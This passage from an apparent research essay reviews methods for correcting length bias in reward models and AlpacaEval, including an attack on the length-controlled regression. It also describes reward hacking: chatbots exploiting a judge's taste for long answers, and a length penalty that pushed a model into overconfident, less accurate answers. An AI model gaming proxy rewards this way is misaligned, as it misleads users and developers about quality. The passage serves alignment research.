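Dubois and colleagues exposed this confusion with an attack. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except strong ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_{m,b}$ lowered it to 12.2%.

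The correction still solves a real problem. One GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because, in the data they analysed, people preferred longer answers much as GPT-4, the benchmark's rater, did. GPT-4's preference became a problem once the benchmark was a public leaderboard, where chatbots could exploit it in ways that Dubois and colleagues think human raters would probably not have rewarded. This resembles the middle position, except that the rater is GPT-4 rather than a person.

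The corrected scores also contain a hint of diminishing returns. All six chatbots tested gained more in going from concise to ordinary answers than from ordinary to detailed ones. The GPT-4 model gained 8.1 points from the first step and 1.6 from the second. The concise answers may have left out something the judge wanted besides length. But the two steps may also differ in size, and the correction may be incomplete.

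Like Arena's style control, this correction changes a ranking but not the answers, whereas correcting the reward model changes what chatbots learn to write.

### Subtracting a curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a reward model's scores without retraining it. They treat each score as the sum of an answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

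$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(L)$$

One way to estimate the length bonus at 300 words is to take a large set of scored answers and fit a line through the scores of those with similar lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight. Repeating this at every length traces a curve. The curve is then subtracted from the scores, and what is left is taken as true quality.

This works only if average true quality is the same at every length. The mortgage rater's choices violate that assumption, since she picks 300 words over 100 in 88% of them. If all the answers were for her, the curve would include her preference, and the two lengths would get the same corrected score on average.

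Huang and colleagues recognise that the assumption can fail and add a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract, where 0 leaves the scores alone and 1 removes the whole curve. On RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two answers, removing the whole curve improved 33 reward models by about three points on average. But always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time there, so the test favours such a correction whether or not readers want more detail. The best constant was 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole curve and makes shorter answers score higher.

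They also used the corrected scores to train two chatbots by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning step. In one run, the correction shortened answers from 2,404 characters to 1,867 and raised the win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval from 41.8% to 51.4%. That measure doesn't reward length, so it might not reflect a loss of useful detail in the shorter answers. Eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following provide a more independent check. In the same run, the average score on these tests fell from 62.7 to 60.5 after ordinary training, but only to 61.9 with the correction. The correction made this drop smaller in all four combinations of chatbot and reward model. It apparently didn't harm these skills, but most of the tests have short, checkable answers and wouldn't show whether advice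 had become too thin.

*Reward Bias Substitution* tried the same correction on five reward models. With all AlpacaEval answers pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher after the correction. Using one curve for all prompts can cancel the average effect of length while correcting too much on some prompts and too little on others.

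FiMi-RM, the method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, corrects for length during training. It first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict that model's score from the answer's length alone. Finally, it trains the reward model further to predict the human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. In this last stage, training alternates between the two networks every eight steps so that the small one can pick up any remaining dependence on length.

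The fitted curve flattens after about 100 tokens, so a linear penalty strong enough to cancel the early rise would lower the scores of long answers by more than their length had raised them. FiMi-RM avoids this overcorrection, but it is still designed to remove any relationship between length and score. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human choice.

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where people chose the longer answer | Pairs where people chose the shorter answer |
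|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed. Chatbots trained with DPO on FiMi-RM's judgements wrote answers about 30% shorter than those trained on the ordinary reward model's judgements. With no correction for length, GPT-4 still preferred the FiMi-RM-trained Qwen chatbot's answers to the starting model's 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the Qwen chatbot trained on the ordinary reward model's judgements. For Gemma, the figures were 62% and 60%.

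These results favour the error reading, since removing the influence of length does not seem to have made the answers worse on average, even according to a judge that tends to like long answers. But an average can hide worse answers to the questions that needed detail, and no people judged the answers. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the right correlation is zero, since people usually rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones and sometimes explicitly ask for a longer answer.

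### Letting the prompt decide

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the influence of length vary with the question. Their reward model combines a quality score $q$ and a length score $\ell$, using a weight $w$ that it computes from the prompt alone:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Training pushes $\ell$ to rise with length and $q$ to be unrelated to length. The weight could then be near zero for a question about the capital of Australia and large for the mortgage question.

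They compared this adaptive model with two corrections that treat all prompts alike. One balances the training pairs by length, as Singhal and colleagues did. The other, Odin, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. The table gives results on WebGPT's human choices.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures where people chose the longer answer | Failures on other pairs |
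|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | -0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| Odin | 57.9% | -0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | -0.02 | 30% | 47% |

Bu and colleagues call pairs in which people chose the longer answer "length-sensitive". The uniform corrections more than doubled failures on these pairs, and the paper concludes that the corrections harm questions for which people want detail. That conclusion goes too far, because the label depends on which answer won, not on what the question asked. Any reward model that stops favouring longer answers will fail more often where the longer answer won and less often where it lost. FiMi-RM shows the same trade-off.

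The adaptive model's overall accuracy is better evidence that the value of length depends on the question. The model was four or five points more accurate than the uniform corrections, while its scores had almost no overall correlation with length. Its one-point lead over the ordinary model is less secure, because with two other base models the adaptive version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one. It was still more accurate than both uniform corrections in those cases.

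Bu and colleagues then trained chatbots with PPO against each reward model. They had GPT-4o compare each chatbot's answers with those of the chatbot trained on the ordinary reward, whose answers were 32% longer than the starting model's.

| Reward used in training | Length compared with the starting model | Beats the ordinary chatbot | Loses to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pairs | 37% shorter | 25% | 45% |
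| Odin | 4% longer | 28% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 15% longer | 37% | 28% |

The middle position predicts this ordering, in which the chatbot whose answers grew moderately did best and the one whose answers shrank a great deal did worst. On prompts from the "length-sensitive" group, the balanced version lost 56% of comparisons and won 20%. The evidence would be stronger with human judges, and the chatbots probably differ in more than length.

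A developer could also write the distinction between prompts into the reward by hand. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds a reward from an incentive for length, a penalty for repetition, a measure of relevance and a distinction between types of question. The repetition penalty directly targets one kind of padding.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

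The clearest harm from a length correction appears in an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Its researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, with GRPO. They subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8 and repeated each setting four times with different random seeds.

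| Measure | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the chatbot expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The chatbot became more confident but less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer choices. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty affected neither its confidence nor its TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

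According to the paper, optimization moved to another feature that raises the reward model's score. A length penalty discourages cautious phrases because they add words, and reward models tend to score the resulting confidence highly. The paper's term for this is *reward bias substitution*.

The experiment counts against the idea that developers can suppress length without doing harm, but it isn't a clean test of the middle position. The penalty made longer answers score worse instead of only removing their bonus. At $\lambda = 8$, an extra 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points, and by the Bradley-Terry formula an answer with an 8-point lead wins more than 99.9% of the time. The penalty was also equally steep for short and long answers, and these answers averaged only about 150 words to begin with. A gentler penalty that began at 600 words might have done no damage.

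A developer who checked the corrected reward only on a fixed set of answers could have missed the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such test can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. The trained chatbot writes new answers, which depend partly on the model that training started from. The proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test set. The test results must be the same in all four cases, but training ends differently.

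The mortgage rater shows how this can happen. Suppose the ordinary score rises by 1 for every 100 words, the correction removes that rise, and $\beta$ is 1, so that ordinary training adds 100 words to the average answer. A chatbot that starts at 200 words would end at 300 with the ordinary score and stay at 200 with the corrected one. The correction lowers the rater's value by 0.75, because she wanted the extra words. A chatbot that starts at 500 words would end at 600 with the ordinary score and stay at 500 with the corrected one, so the same correction raises her value by 0.75. The reward model's results on a fixed set of answers are the same in both cases.

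Changing the strength of the correction wouldn't suit both chatbots. According to the paper, a smaller correction can fix overcorrection that comes from subtracting too much, but usually not overcorrection that comes from removing something informative. If the middle position is right, length is informative at 200 words and misleading at 500, so a correction with a single slope will be wrong at some lengths.

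The remedy is to train or select answers with the corrected reward, compare them with answers from the uncorrected reward, and measure both their true quality and other features such as confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveys reports all of this. Five, including those by Bu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, show true quality falling in at least one setting.

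### Limiting all optimization or only length

If length is worth rewarding up to a point, the most direct correction is to stop rewarding it there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, develop a general method for rewards with several components. They call the value at which more of a component starts to lower true quality its *proxy point*. Their most successful version keeps the trained model as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each component to reach its proxy point:

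$$\text{minimize KL distance, subject to } v_j = \theta_j \text{ for every component } j$$

Here $v_j$ is the average reward from component $j$ and $\theta_j$ is its proxy point. The algorithm adjusts a separate weight for each component during training. When a component's reward is below its proxy point, its weight rises. When the reward is above, the weight can become negative, which pulls the reward back down. A version that maximized the rewards under the constraint that none exceed its proxy point did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Setting the proxy points 10% too low or 10% too high also gave worse results.

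The experiments didn't test length. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose. The experiments used other automatic measures in place of human judgement. The work therefore shows that the method can function, but not that it would find the right length for a chatbot's answers.

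The usual alternative is early stopping, in which developers end training when human ratings begin to fall. This guards against the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and in their experiments a KL penalty had the same effect. Both methods limit everything that training changes. When Dai and colleagues tested the constrained method with a single learned reward model, the constraint also applied to the whole score, with no separate limit on length.

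If training changed only the length of answers, a developer could just stop it early. In the earlier toy model, that would mean stopping when the average answer reaches 400 words, where the mortgage rater's value peaks. But suppose training also improves accuracy. Each answer has an accuracy score that is unrelated to its length and adds equally to the reward and to the rater's value. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model. The rest of the example is unchanged, including the starting average of 200 words.

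| Method | Average length | Gain from length | Gain from accuracy | Total gain | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at her best length ($\beta = 0.5$) | 400 words | +1 | +2 | +3 | 4 nats |
| Stop when her total value peaks ($\beta = 0.25$) | 600 words | 0 | +4 | +4 | 16 nats |
| End the length reward at 400 words ($\beta = 0.25$) | 400 words | +1.2 | +4 | +5.2 | 10.3 nats |

A developer who watches overall ratings would stop at 600 words, because until then the gains in accuracy outweigh the harm from extra length. Stopping at 400 words avoids that harm but gives up half the improvement in accuracy. The bounded reward gets the full improvement without the excess length. Its gain from length is slightly above 1 because answers also cluster more closely around 400 words.

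In this example the bounded reward doesn't need to penalise long answers. Once the bonus ends, nothing in the reward favours 600 words over 400, and the starting model seldom wrote more than 400. But if accurate answers tended to be longer, training for accuracy would keep making answers longer. Moskovitz and colleagues warn of the same weakness in limits that merely stop rewarding a component, and their method of holding the component at a target would prevent this. Early stopping would still be useful, since the accuracy score may also become unreliable if training pushes it too far.

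The harder problem is finding where the bonus should end. A learned reward model has no separate length component, so developers would first have to isolate one, as Huang and colleagues and Bu and colleagues try to do. They would also need human judgements of answers shorter and longer than the best length. A single average target isn't enough, because the best length depends on the question. Li and colleagues' rescaled reward adapts to the chatbot's usual answer length for each prompt, but that may not be the length the reader wants.
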